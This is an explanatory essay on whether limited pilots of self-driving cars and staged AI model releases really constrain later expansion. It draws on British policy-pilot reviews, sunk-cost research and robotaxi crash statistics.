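# Do limited pilots constrain the later expansion of autonomous systems?

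## What is a pilot, and when does it count as a constraint?

Governments and companies often introduce self-driving cars and powerful AI models in stages, with a small trial first and wider use later. A city might admit 50 driverless cars to a few districts and have 1,000 across town two years later. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, expanded its driverless fleet in Wuhan even faster, from five cars to 300 in a year, according to company figures that James reported in *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi fleet in Wuhan goes from five to 300* (2023). The officials who admitted the first 50 cars would probably say they allowed more because the trial went well, and that may be true. It is also possible that the trial did not decide the expansion, because the company had already ordered the other 950 cars and nobody at city hall would have treated a bad result as a reason to stop. The two cases look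 identical from outside because they differ in what would have happened if the trial had gone badly, which nobody can observe directly.

### Cars, models and stages

A *pilot* is real use of a system that is limited in place, time, number or users and presented as a step before a decision on wider use. A *gate* is the decision point where the pilot's results can stop, delay or narrow the next stage. A pilot can run without a gate at the end. For example, if a city's permit for self-driving cars doesn't limit fleet size, the operator can go from 50 cars to 1,000 by buying more, without any official decision.

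Self-driving cars usually start with a *safety driver*, a person in the test car who can take over. The company later removes that person, and a car that carries paying passengers with no human driving is called a *robotaxi*. A *deployment permit* is California's permission to offer such a vehicle to the public outside a testing programme. At each stage the car has an *operational design domain*, which SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021) defines as the operating conditions the makers designed the system for, including geography, weather, time of day and type of road. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A pilot can therefore expand with no change in the number of vehicles, for example when fifty robotaxis that drove only on dry suburban streets start driving at night, in rain or on freeways.

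The same standard sorts driving systems into levels, and three of them matter for pilots. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises throughout. At level 3, the system does all the driving inside its domain, but a person must stay ready to take over on request. At level 4, nobody has to be ready, because the system can bring the car to a stable stop when something fails. Robotaxis are level 4. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2025) has proposed regulations that define an "autonomous vehicle" as level 3 or above. Under that definition, a company could sell a level 2 system to a million drivers without going through the permit stages.

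AI developers follow a similar sequence. In a *staged release*, a company gives a model to a small group, or puts out a weaker version, before releasing it more widely. In a *restricted preview*, only selected organisations have access. At *general release*, any customer can use the model, normally with *safeguards* (measures that block or redirect dangerous requests). The parallel with cars is imperfect because an outside authority can usually withhold a permit for a city's robotaxi trial, whereas AI developers have often decided for themselves whether to release a model more widely.

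### When is a pilot not a pilot?

The UK Cabinet Office commissioned a review of policy pilots, in which ministries try out a new benefit or service in a few areas before introducing it nationally. The review, *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), proposed using the word "pilot" only for rigorous early evaluations that happen before national roll-out, while the policy is "still open to adjustment in the light of the evidence compiled". Many trials would struggle to meet that last condition.

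The review team gathered details of 123 past and planned pilots in nine departments and interviewed 31 people, including three ministers. Jowell wrote that some schemes departments called pilots were "patently not pilots", because the government had settled both the policy and its delivery from the outset. Roll-out had also "too often" begun before the findings were in.

It is unclear how often pilots are run on a policy that is already fixed, since Jowell gave no count. Later accounts state the finding a little more strongly. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) quotes it as "many pilots aren't pilots!" *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013), the record of a seminar at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, also says "many" were not really pilots, either because nobody evaluated them or because ministers decided before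 the evaluators reported. Jowell's review said "some" schemes had a fixed policy, and "some" is probably the safer word.

People run pilots for different reasons. Ettelt and colleagues studied three health and social care programmes in England and found four purposes, which were testing whether a policy works, starting to carry it out, showing other places how to do it, and learning how to run it. Only the first assumes that the policy might turn out not to work. A robotaxi trial can serve all four purposes at once, as the company learns the streets, gets residents used to an empty driver's seat, and collects crash data. But a trial can succeed as a demonstration without having had any power over later expansion.

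### A four-part test

Whether a pilot constrained the expansion after it comes down to four questions:

1. Did anyone fix a criterion beforehand?
2. Did anyone collect results relevant to the decision?
3. Could someone refuse the next stage?
4. Did anyone stop, delay or narrow anything because of the results?

If the city never set a criterion, such as how many injuries or blocked ambulances per million miles would be too many, its officials can call almost any result encouraging. Jowell doubted that governments would set clear criteria, and expected officials to hedge any published definition of success until it became "void for vagueness". Even a precise criterion can reveal little about how the trial went. The California DMV makes most applicants for a deployment permit certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles, which a company can reach with a good or a poor record, though the state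 also asks for a separate safety case.

A pilot can constrain a decision only if relevant results arrive before the decision is made. Jowell describes a British scheme, the New Deal for Lone Parents, which gave single parents on benefits a personal adviser to help them find work. It opened in eight areas in the summer of 1997, and in April 1998 the government extended it across Britain to all lone parents making a new or repeat claim. The evaluators found that after 18 months the number of lone parents on the benefit was 3.3 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The evaluation was sound enough, but this result came too late to inform the April decision.

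For a pilot to act as a gate, someone must have the power to refuse expansion. Jowell's best example is a trial of salaried public defenders in the English criminal courts, where the responsible department had made no promise to extend the scheme unless its benefits proved greater than its costs. For cars in the United States, it is not obvious who has this power. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, explains that manufacturers test their own vehicles and certify that they meet federal safety standards. Permission for self-driving trials on public streets comes from the states. In a staged AI release, the person who can refuse may be an executive of the company that wants to sell the model. That still counts as a gate if the executive would really use the power, though the company can also waive it.

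The question about stopping, delaying or narrowing is the hardest to answer, because it requires showing that the pilot caused the change. Earnings Top-Up, a benefit for low-paid workers without children, was piloted in eight British areas from 1996 and never went national. But an election had brought in a new government that preferred other measures, such as a minimum wage, and the evaluation was mixed, with some people kept in work but low take-up. The Department of Health's clinics to help people stop smoking spread from 26 pilot zones to every health authority, but the pilot changed how they worked. It showed that a voucher scheme for free nicotine replacement was failing, and the department replaced the vouchers with prescriptions. Counting only the programmes that stopped would include Earnings Top-Up and miss the clinics, even though the clinics are the clearer case of a pilot acting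 as a constraint.

The order of events is also a poor guide to whether a pilot shaped policy. A researcher at the LSHTM seminar recalled a pilot that seemed, from the sequence, to have done so, but senior people in the department had made the policy before the evaluators finished their report, apparently without reference to the research. A former civil servant at the same seminar partly defended this, saying that if a pilot was going to work, people in the department knew it before the report arrived. The timing of a decision therefore does not prove whether officials used the results. Written reasons for the decision help to establish this, but a case in which the results were bad helps much more.

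### What refusals can and cannot show

Even if every pilot led to expansion, the pilots could still have been real constraints, most simply because their results may have been good. Counting how often expansion was refused therefore cannot settle by itself whether pilots constrain it.

Suppose nine pilots in ten go well. A perfect gate will then let nine in ten expand, while an empty gate will let all of them expand. An empty gate will always produce ten expansions in a row, and a perfect gate will do so with probability 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. Ten straight expansions therefore favour the empty gate by less than three to one, which is weak evidence. Thirty in a row would favour it by more than twenty to one, but a regulator with a handful of applicants will not see thirty. The nine-in-ten rate is also an assumption. If pilots nearly always go well, even a long run of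 approvals provides little evidence about whether the gate is empty.

Good pilot results and political pressure to expand can arrive together, and then it is impossible to tell from the expansion alone which of them caused it. Britain's Education Maintenance Allowance paid teenagers from poorer families to stay in education. Its pilots, which began in 15 areas in 1999, showed clear improvements in the numbers staying on. Meanwhile, MPs from neighbouring constituencies were pressing hard for the money for their own areas. The scheme went national, and either the results or the pressure might have been enough to bring that about.

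An approval process can constrain companies without refusing any of them, because a strict standard can deter those that would fail. Suppose twenty companies want to run robotaxis and eight of them are not safe enough. In a city with a strict, well-known standard, the eight stay away, and the other twelve apply and pass. In a city that approves anyone who fills in the form, all twenty apply and pass. Neither city has refused anyone, but the second has eight unsafe companies on its streets. The strict standard's effect appears in companies' decisions to withdraw an application, delay a launch, keep safety drivers for longer or ask for a smaller operational design domain than they wanted.

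A strong gate may refuse almost nobody because it deters applicants, but a useless gate may also refuse almost nobody, and its defenders can always claim that it deters. Rare refusals are therefore not evidence that a gate is either strong or useless. Anyone who claims deterrence should be able to point to an application that a company withdrew or a launch that it postponed, and to some sign that the standard was the reason. Refusals need the same scrutiny, since an authority can turn an applicant down because of missing paperwork or a change of mayor. The most informative cases are those where a pilot went badly, or at least badly enough to cause a dispute, while the decision on expansion was still open.

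### Before and after expansion

A *suspension* halts or narrows a service after it has been allowed to grow. California has both pilots and suspensions. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for deployment, and the department can separately restrict fleet size, location, speed or the weather in which vehicles operate when needed for public safety.

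A suspension is evidence that an authority will act once it sees a problem, which is a narrower claim than that a staged system works. Suspensions are naturally offered as proof of the broader claim because they are easier to find in the public record than refusals. If the city's 1,000 cars start blocking fire engines and officials order half of them off the road, the trial with 50 cars did not constrain the expansion, because officials acted only after the larger fleet caused problems. Perhaps no trial of 50 cars could have revealed the fault, in which case the suspension was the best tool anyone had, but residents still bore the risk until then.

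The two instruments also tend to place the *burden of proof*, the duty to produce the evidence, on different people. At a gate, the company has to make the case for growth, and the fleet stays at 50 while doubts or delays persist. After expansion, the authority usually has to justify taking something away from an operator with a thousand cars, a payroll and regular passengers, so doubt and delay favour the operator. The distinction can blur when a suspension ends. If officials demand new tests before the cars return, the return is itself a gate, and the same four questions apply to it.

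## Why might a pilot lead to expansion whatever it finds?

In October 2006 Ivan Lewis, the minister for care services in England, told a conference that individual budgets would soon become national policy. An individual budget is a sum that people who need social care can spend on services they choose, instead of taking what the local council arranges. Thirteen councils were piloting the budgets at the time, and a randomised trial of whether they worked was still running. Lewis may well have been right about the budgets, but the trial's results could no longer have much effect on the decision to expand them, because a minister with the power to hold the policy back had already approved it.

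A pilot can also lead to expansion even when nobody has decided in advance to expand. Supporters may organise before the results come in, or officials may be reluctant to write off money already spent. An early approval can become a precedent for later ones, and the rules may require critics to prove that the programme should stop.

### Pilots of a policy already chosen

Ettelt and colleagues reconstructed the events around Lewis's announcement in their study of three English health and social care programmes, using interviews with 31 officials, evaluators and local managers and more than 50 policy documents. The individual budgets trial began as something close to a real test. The 13 councils varied in how well they performed, and the evaluators randomly assigned people either to receive a budget or to keep their usual services. Lewis took office less than a year into the programme and soon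 came to believe in budgets. After his announcement, the councils had to prepare to offer budgets routinely while explaining to people in the control group why they couldn't have one yet, although everyone in the trial was to get access after six months. A bad result could in principle still have stopped the policy, but only if the minister had been willing to retreat in public. According to LSHTM's seminar record, people in Britain often see such U-turns as weak leadership.

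The Department of Health ran a randomised trial of telehealth, which lets clinicians monitor symptoms such as high blood pressure remotely. The trial had more than 6,000 participants in three areas, some of whom received telecare, which provides safety alerts for people who use social care. A randomised trial assumes that nobody yet knows whether the treatment works, but the department also paid for a network that encouraged local health organisations to consider investing in the same technology. Interviewees told Ettelt and colleagues that a key motive for such a large trial was to convince professionals who were resisting the technology. When officials commission a trial to persuade people, they have a strong reason to play down the results if they are bad.

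In the third programme, 29 local partnerships set up over 600 projects to keep older people healthy and out of hospital. Officials first wanted to learn which kinds of project suited which places. By the time they asked the evaluators to measure whether the programme as a whole was effective, it was too late to select control groups. The evaluators had to construct a comparison from a national household survey and treat hundreds of unlike projects as one policy. Findings produced this way probably could not have forced anyone to stop.

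Ettelt and colleagues deliberately picked programmes with extensive independent evaluation, which officials were comfortable discussing. These were among the better pilots, so weaker ones probably didn't constrain ministers any more. But three programmes from one department in one decade can't show how often ministers commit early.

Brookings' *Scaling up social policies*, a commentary on why governments test so little, points out that an evaluation with a null or negative result uses up resources and wins no votes. It can also make a politician look indecisive beside rivals who already "have the right answers". And a social programme doesn't crash as an aircraft does, so its backers can blame a failure on something else. That last point applies less well to robotaxis, which can crash in public.

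Some politically motivated pilots are not steps towards expansion. At the LSHTM seminar, Philip Davies, who had worked on the Cabinet Office review of pilots, described a "long grass theory", in which ministers launch a pilot to put off an awkward issue. Other participants said that departments sometimes run a pilot because they can't afford anything larger. A pilot can therefore be a substitute for a national programme or the start of one, and knowing that politics shaped it isn't enough to tell whether the politics favoured expansion.

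### Supporters who arrive before the evidence

A *constituency* is the people and organisations that gain from a programme and will defend it. Scott Wallsten, an economist who has advocated policy experiments, argues in the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* that constituencies form faster than evidence accumulates. As soon as a programme opens, companies invest in it, consultants learn its rules and officials build routines around it. Useful data takes longer to gather, and few programmes are designed so that cause and effect are easy to establish. By the time anyone has a finding, people are debating who would lose if the programme ended rather than whether it worked.

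Wallsten argues that more data may not help, because each side funds and publicises the research that suits it. He traces this to the reason for calling a programme an experiment. Proponents choose the label when opposition would block a permanent programme, and sceptics accept it because they are promised a later review. The two sides can then agree to start without agreeing on what success would mean. Participants at the LSHTM seminar had similarly noticed that professional groups may be less likely to object to a proposal presented as a pilot.

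The staff who run a pilot can also come to want it to continue, even if they have no money at stake. Ettelt (2014), in *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing*, observed that local managers understandably worry that an evaluation will find too little improvement and that the programme will be scrapped after all their work.

Wallsten's main case is the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, a scheme for sharing a band of radio spectrum in the United States. Federal users, including the military, have first claim on the band. Companies that bought licences at auction come next, and anyone else can use whatever is unused. Automated systems keep the users from interfering with one another. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, proposed the scheme in 2012. Mobile carriers wanted longer licences with an expectation of renewal, while cable companies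 liked the plan for small local networks. Several commissioners described the scheme as experimental. In 2014, Commissioner Michael O'Rielly called it "one big experiment" and said the FCC would remain free to alter it.

The FCC did alter the scheme in 2018, adopting larger licence areas and longer terms, which supporters called a sensible adjustment and critics said favoured the carriers. Wallsten thinks the changes came from bargaining between groups that had grown up around the scheme, not from experimental results. By February 2026, sharing worked technically, interference with federal users had been minimal, and deployment had grown substantially. Yet speakers from different sides at a panel that month still couldn't agree on how to measure success, and companies that had invested under the existing rules were warning the FCC not to change them. Wallsten concludes that such a programme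 is really a permanent one whose terms are periodically renegotiated.

The case is good evidence that a scheme with no agreed measure of success can run for over a decade without anyone settling whether it worked. It is weaker evidence that constituencies keep failing programmes going, because the technical results were mostly good and a neutral judge might have kept the scheme too. The FCC was also able to change the terms after companies had invested, even if bargaining drove the change. And this is only one case, which Wallsten chose because it illustrates the pattern "unusually clearly".

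He also names two pilots that did end. At the end of 2025, Texas closed a demonstration project that had integrated care for people with both Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes for mainly older and mainly poorer people. In Wallsten's reading, the state defused the fight over who would lose by moving the members to other coverage. The US patent office had repeatedly extended another pilot since 2013 but let it lapse in December 2024, citing concerns about recovering the administrative costs through fees. Wallsten says this pilot never created a constituency strong enough to force a renewal.

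His explanation of the patent case is close to circular, because the main sign that the pilot's supporters were weak is that it ended. Eleven years of extensions suggest that somebody valued it. Still, he attributes neither ending to an evaluation that found the programme wasn't working. He adds that some experiments stop because legislators wrote an end date into the law and then let it take effect.

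If Wallsten is right, the danger depends on how much people invest and how hard it would be to use the investment elsewhere. He borrows this point from the economist Oliver Williamson, who in 1976 analysed contracts in which a company bids for the right to run a local monopoly such as cable television. Once the company has built its network, neither side can easily hold the other to the original terms. A robotaxi company can leave somewhat more easily because it can drive its cars to another city. But it can't move its depot, and its local staff, regular passengers and landlords will probably come to the hearing to object if officials propose to end the service.

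### Money already spent

A *sunk cost* is money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. Suppose a city has spent 90 on a pilot and needs to spend another 30 to complete the expansion, with all figures in millions. If the completed service will be worth 50, the city should continue, because it pays 30 and gets 50. If the service will be worth only 20, the city should stop, because it would pay 30 to get 20. The 90 is gone in either case:

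| Worth of the completed service | Total result if the city continues | Total result if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −90 − 30 + 50 = −70 | −90 |
| 20 | −90 − 30 + 20 = −100 | −90 |

The sunk-cost error is to continue in the second case because stopping would "waste" the 90. Finishing in the first case isn't an error, even though the whole venture loses 70 and nobody should have started it at a total cost of 120. The error is therefore hard to identify from outside, because somebody who sees a city expand a disappointing pilot after spending heavily on it could be seeing either case. A wrong estimate can also conceal the error, if officials who have spent the 90 convince themselves that a service worth 20 is worth 50.

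Whether expansion is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. If the expanded service would be worth 50 to the operator and its passengers but would do 25 of harm to other road users, its net worth is 25, which is less than the 30 still to be spent. A company that ignored the harm would compare 50 with 30 and choose to expand, without making any sunk-cost error.

*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) reported the classic experiment on whether people keep putting money into failing projects. Participants played a financial executive who gave $10 million of development money to one of a company's two product divisions. They then learned how both divisions had done over the following five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Other participants read that somebody else had made the first choice. People gave far more to a failing division when they had chosen it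 themselves. This tendency, called escalation of commitment, could lead officials to expand a pilot that had failed, since the officials who judge a pilot are often the ones who launched it.

The finding has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Their participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, and who had made the first choice made no detectable difference. However, they left out a step that could matter. Staw had asked the people who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, which Białek and colleagues thought would confuse the test. An official who launches a pilot has usually had to justify it to somebody, so Staw's version may be closer to political life. A later preregistered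 study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result.

In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) used experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the first investment themselves and the news came with a financial loss. This leaves some role for responsibility, but under narrower conditions than Staw's result suggested.

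Research on sunk costs more generally is just as uneven. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that theatre customers who had paid more for a season ticket went to more plays over the next six months. Bogdanov (2026) reports that people who had put in more mental effort were more likely to carry on when the next step was demanding. But Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual bias only in imaginary scenarios. When participants had real money at stake, those who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, call the effect "empirically elusive".

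The best evidence from real organisations concerns company mergers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied deals in which the buyer had agreed to pay with a fixed number of shares. If the stock market as a whole rises between the binding agreement and the final payment, the buyer ends up paying more for the same business. Buyers that had paid more by chance were less likely to sell the business later. Raising the chance part of the cost from the 25th to the 75th percentile cut the rate of later sales by 8 to 9 per cent. The effect was concentrated in the years when the chief executive who made the acquisition was still in charge.

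An effect of that size would change some close decisions about expansion but leave most others unchanged. It also suggests that an official who inherits a pilot might judge it more objectively than the one who launched it. But Lewis inherited the individual budgets pilot and still committed to it early, apparently just because he believed in the policy. Staw's mechanism therefore doesn't explain the clearest case of early commitment in the research on English pilots.

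### Precedent and the burden of proof

Precedent can push towards expansion even if officials ignore what they have spent. Suppose a city lets one company grow from 50 robotaxis to 200 on the basis of a year with two minor injuries, and a second company then applies with the same record. The city may have since learned that a year with 50 cars is weak evidence of safety, but it will find it awkward to refuse the second company what it gave the first. Councils faced a similar pressure during the individual budgets trial, when they had to tell clients without a budget why others had one.

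There is less direct evidence for this mechanism than for the others, and it can work in either direction. If the city had refused the first company because one year with two injuries was too little evidence, the second would have faced a tougher standard from the start. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) argues that sticking with a past decision can create stability. That stability matters because companies will be slow to build in a city that changes its mind after every bad month.

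The burden of proof matters most when a pilot's results are unclear, as they often are. Suppose that out of ten pilots, two clearly succeed, two clearly fail and six have unclear results. With the same evidence, a city that expands only after clear success will expand two, while one that expands unless someone proves failure will expand eight. Wallsten warns that if the default is to continue until someone proves failure, the experiment "will almost certainly continue". By his argument, failure is hard to prove because critics would need a definition of it that the other side accepts.

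The stricter rule also leads to mistakes, because the city will lose some good services among the six pilots with unclear results. Which mistake is worse depends on what is at stake. Officials might reasonably extend a harmless scheme on weak evidence but require much better evidence before putting a thousand driverless cars on the road.

### When the question is how, not whether

The main counterargument is that early commitment can be reasonable when officials are using a pilot to introduce a policy or learn how to run it, rather than to test whether it works. Participants at the LSHTM seminar pointed out that governments win elections partly on what they believe in. A minister with a mandate for individual budgets could fairly say that voters had approved the principle and that the pilot was meant to work out the details.

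The pilot councils had no established method for working out how large a person's budget should be, so they developed one, with a good deal of steering from the department. They were also supposed to merge several streams of public money into each budget, but this proved largely infeasible. Results like these can change a policy a great deal without stopping it. At the seminar, Davies described a more cautious approach, in which a government introduces a policy in stages, goes only as far as the evidence supports, and runs further pilots where it is still unsure.

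Officials should say at the start whether a pilot is meant to promote a policy or to question it. Ettelt suggests that they explain this, and adds that a randomised trial may be the wrong tool if the aim is promotion. Confusion about the aim caused problems in the telehealth programme. Some local managers had applied because they expected to show how to run the service, but they found themselves in an experiment whose rules barred them from enrolling their existing users.

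The reply also works only as long as the question of how to introduce a policy can be kept separate from the question of whether to have it. If the councils had found no workable way to calculate a budget, they would have raised the second question, and a minister who had already promised the policy to the country would have found it hard to consider dropping it. With self-driving cars, the two questions are harder to separate from the outset. A city that has decided it wants robotaxis can sensibly use 50 of them to find out where they should pick people up and how firefighters should move one that is blocking a street. But if those 50 cars are also its main evidence on whether the service is safe enough to expand, the city has committed itself to expansion before collecting that evidence.

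## How much can a small pilot show about safety?

Suppose a city's 50 robotaxis drive a total of 2.5 million miles in their first year and nobody dies. Crashes on American roads kill about one person for every 92 million miles driven, so average human drivers would almost certainly cover the same distance without a death. A fleet ten times as deadly as those drivers would also have about a three in four chance of finishing the year without one. The city would therefore learn almost nothing about the risk of fatal crashes, though it would probably learn a good deal about minor ones.

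### The rule of three

After *n* miles without an event, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of that event is below about 3/*n* per mile. To see why, let *p* be the chance of an event in any one mile. The chance of *n* miles in a row without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* times *n* is about 3, so any rate above 3/*n* would produce such a record less than one time in twenty.

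California usually requires 50,000 test miles. Completing them without a crash would rule out only rates above 60 crashes per million miles. American drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so a car that crashed 30 times as often could still be consistent with a crash-free test. A car that crashed ten times as often as American drivers would have a 39 per cent chance of completing the test miles without a crash.

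Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to match or beat human drivers. They wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and used national figures for 2013:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
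| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the cars are 20 per cent better and gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, which is the minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. A looser standard doesn't help a small pilot much. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, but even that would take about 64 million miles without a death.

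### What the largest fleet has shown

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven enough miles to provide a lot of evidence about injuries. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts crashes it must report to NHTSA under a federal order and compares them with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that go unreported to the police.

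On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate.

Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical finding on deaths alone. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported that the company's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told him that this was worse than the average American driver's rate of one death per 80 million miles. But with only two fatal crashes, the 95 per cent range runs from about 15 per cent of the average driver's rate to four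 and a half times it. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read company reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded 78 per cent as too minor. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The mileage figures came from Waymo, so the check was not fully independent.

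Critics mostly dispute the human benchmark. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, told Zipper that it isn't fair to compare ordinary human driving with cars that mostly keep to streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's adjustment for location partly corrects for this, but it can't account for the time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That probably explains part of the fall in injuries. It explains much less of the fall in airbag deployments, since an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the seat.

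Another objection is that robotaxis will mostly replace professional drivers. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's for-hire cars and, according to Gothamist, found that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times as high. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* rates the city's for-hire vehicles as 14 times safer than its average driver. City Journal replied that the report used different definitions of serious injury for the two groups, a broad one for all drivers and the taxi regulator's for the for-hire fleet. That criticism makes the 14-fold gap hard to believe. One of the report's authors also said that Waymo hadn't driven enough to support its safety claims, which would also weaken the 1.5 figure.

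Professional drivers are still a reasonable benchmark, but nobody has good public data on them yet. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than average drivers on non-fatal crashes on city streets. The gap is very large, and the disputed points would have to account for all of it for the cars to be no better.

A pilot's result can depend on the choice of benchmark. If the 50 cars drove 2.5 million miles without an injury, the rule of three would put their injury rate below 1.2 per million miles. That limit is well below Waymo's urban benchmark of 3.77 but above Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 0.77. The two benchmarks measure slightly different things, and a city would need to choose between them before seeing the results.

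Waymo's Austin service was still the size of a pilot in 2024. Teoh and colleagues counted two reportable crashes there that year in a little over half a million driverless miles, a rate 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Neither was an injury crash. An official could have cited the overall crash rate to argue against expansion, or the absence of injury crashes to argue for it. Two crashes in that distance are consistent with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

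The same difficulty arose at an earlier stage in Phoenix, where Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020. That year it drove about 74,000 miles without a driver. Even if it had no crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its crash rate would have been about 40 per million miles, roughly nine times the human rate in the area. Waymo had already done years of supervised testing, but the strong evidence from driverless cars came after the service opened.

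### What a small fleet doesn't meet

The rule of three is valid only if future miles resemble past ones, and expansion often brings different driving conditions. Waymo still leaves freeways out of its published comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. A car has almost seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 25 mph, so a good record on city streets is a poor guide to how badly a freeway crash would hurt people.

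Some failures also affect many cars at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and jammed major intersections, as Zipper recounts. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, suggested that the remote staff who help the cars may have played a part. Wuhan has also had a mass stoppage of robotaxis. Counting miles is little use for assessing such failures, because one power cut can affect the whole fleet, so the sample size is the number of power cuts. A 50-car pilot might go a year without one. If one did occur, 50 stationary cars would be a nuisance, whereas 1,000 could block the routes that fire engines need.

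The rule also works for emergency scenes if the city counts scenes instead of miles. If the 50 cars pass 30 fires, crashes or police operations without getting in the way, the failure rate could still be as high as one in ten. At that rate, if 1,000 cars then meet 600 scenes a year, 60 of them could go wrong. Zipper mentions a robotaxi that drove through an active police scene where officers had drawn their guns. An incident like that may never appear in crash statistics. Yarin and Anand (2026) argue more broadly in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

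Software updates also limit what a pilot can show, because the cars used in an expansion may run different software from those in the pilot. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall after its vehicles repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Cummings suggested that a faulty update could be responsible, and Waymo declined to address that possibility directly. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" on their incident data after major updates. Waymo combines data across software versions, arguing that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and says it tests every new version before release.

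A full reset after every update would be too strict, since many updates change little. But even partial resets would hurt small pilots much more than large fleets. A fleet driving three million miles a week covers the 3.9 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table in less than ten days. The 50-car pilot would take more than a year and a half, and few companies would go that long without updating their software.

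### Substitutes for miles

Since pilots have too few serious crashes for a useful count, regulators look at other evidence. California has long collected reports of *disengagements*, which occur when the automated system stops driving during a test and a person takes over. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so even a small fleet produces many of them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why disengagement counts are a poor way to compare companies. Each company chooses its own vehicles, routes and conditions, and the California DMV presents the reports as records of individual permit holders, not as a ranking.

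A company that tests downtown may well record more disengagements than one that tests in quiet suburbs, even if its software is better. If a regulator rewarded low numbers, a company could also lower its count by telling safety drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the test more dangerous. The numbers are more useful for tracking one company on the same routes over time, as long as its instructions to drivers don't change.

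Minor crashes are closer to what a city cares about, and measuring them takes fewer miles than measuring deaths. But they predict serious harm only if the two rise and fall together, and Waymo's results vary by crash type. Its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A company with many minor crashes might be good at avoiding fatal ones, or the reverse. The federal crash reports also lack mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) can use them to compare the mix of crash types but not to establish how often anyone crashes.

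Simulation lets testers create rare situations that a pilot might never encounter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, in simulation and on Michigan's test track. It had six of the 14 driving competencies they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown failures in dangerous situations. A road trial would also have exposed a system this bad within days, but it would have put other road users at risk.

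A good simulated score is harder to trust than a bad one. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), testers make simulated drivers commit human errors, then adjust how often each error occurs until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. They assume that an error made twice as often causes twice as many crashes. This holds only for small changes, so they repeat the adjustment in steps. Even after these adjustments, a system can meet something on the road that the model leaves out.

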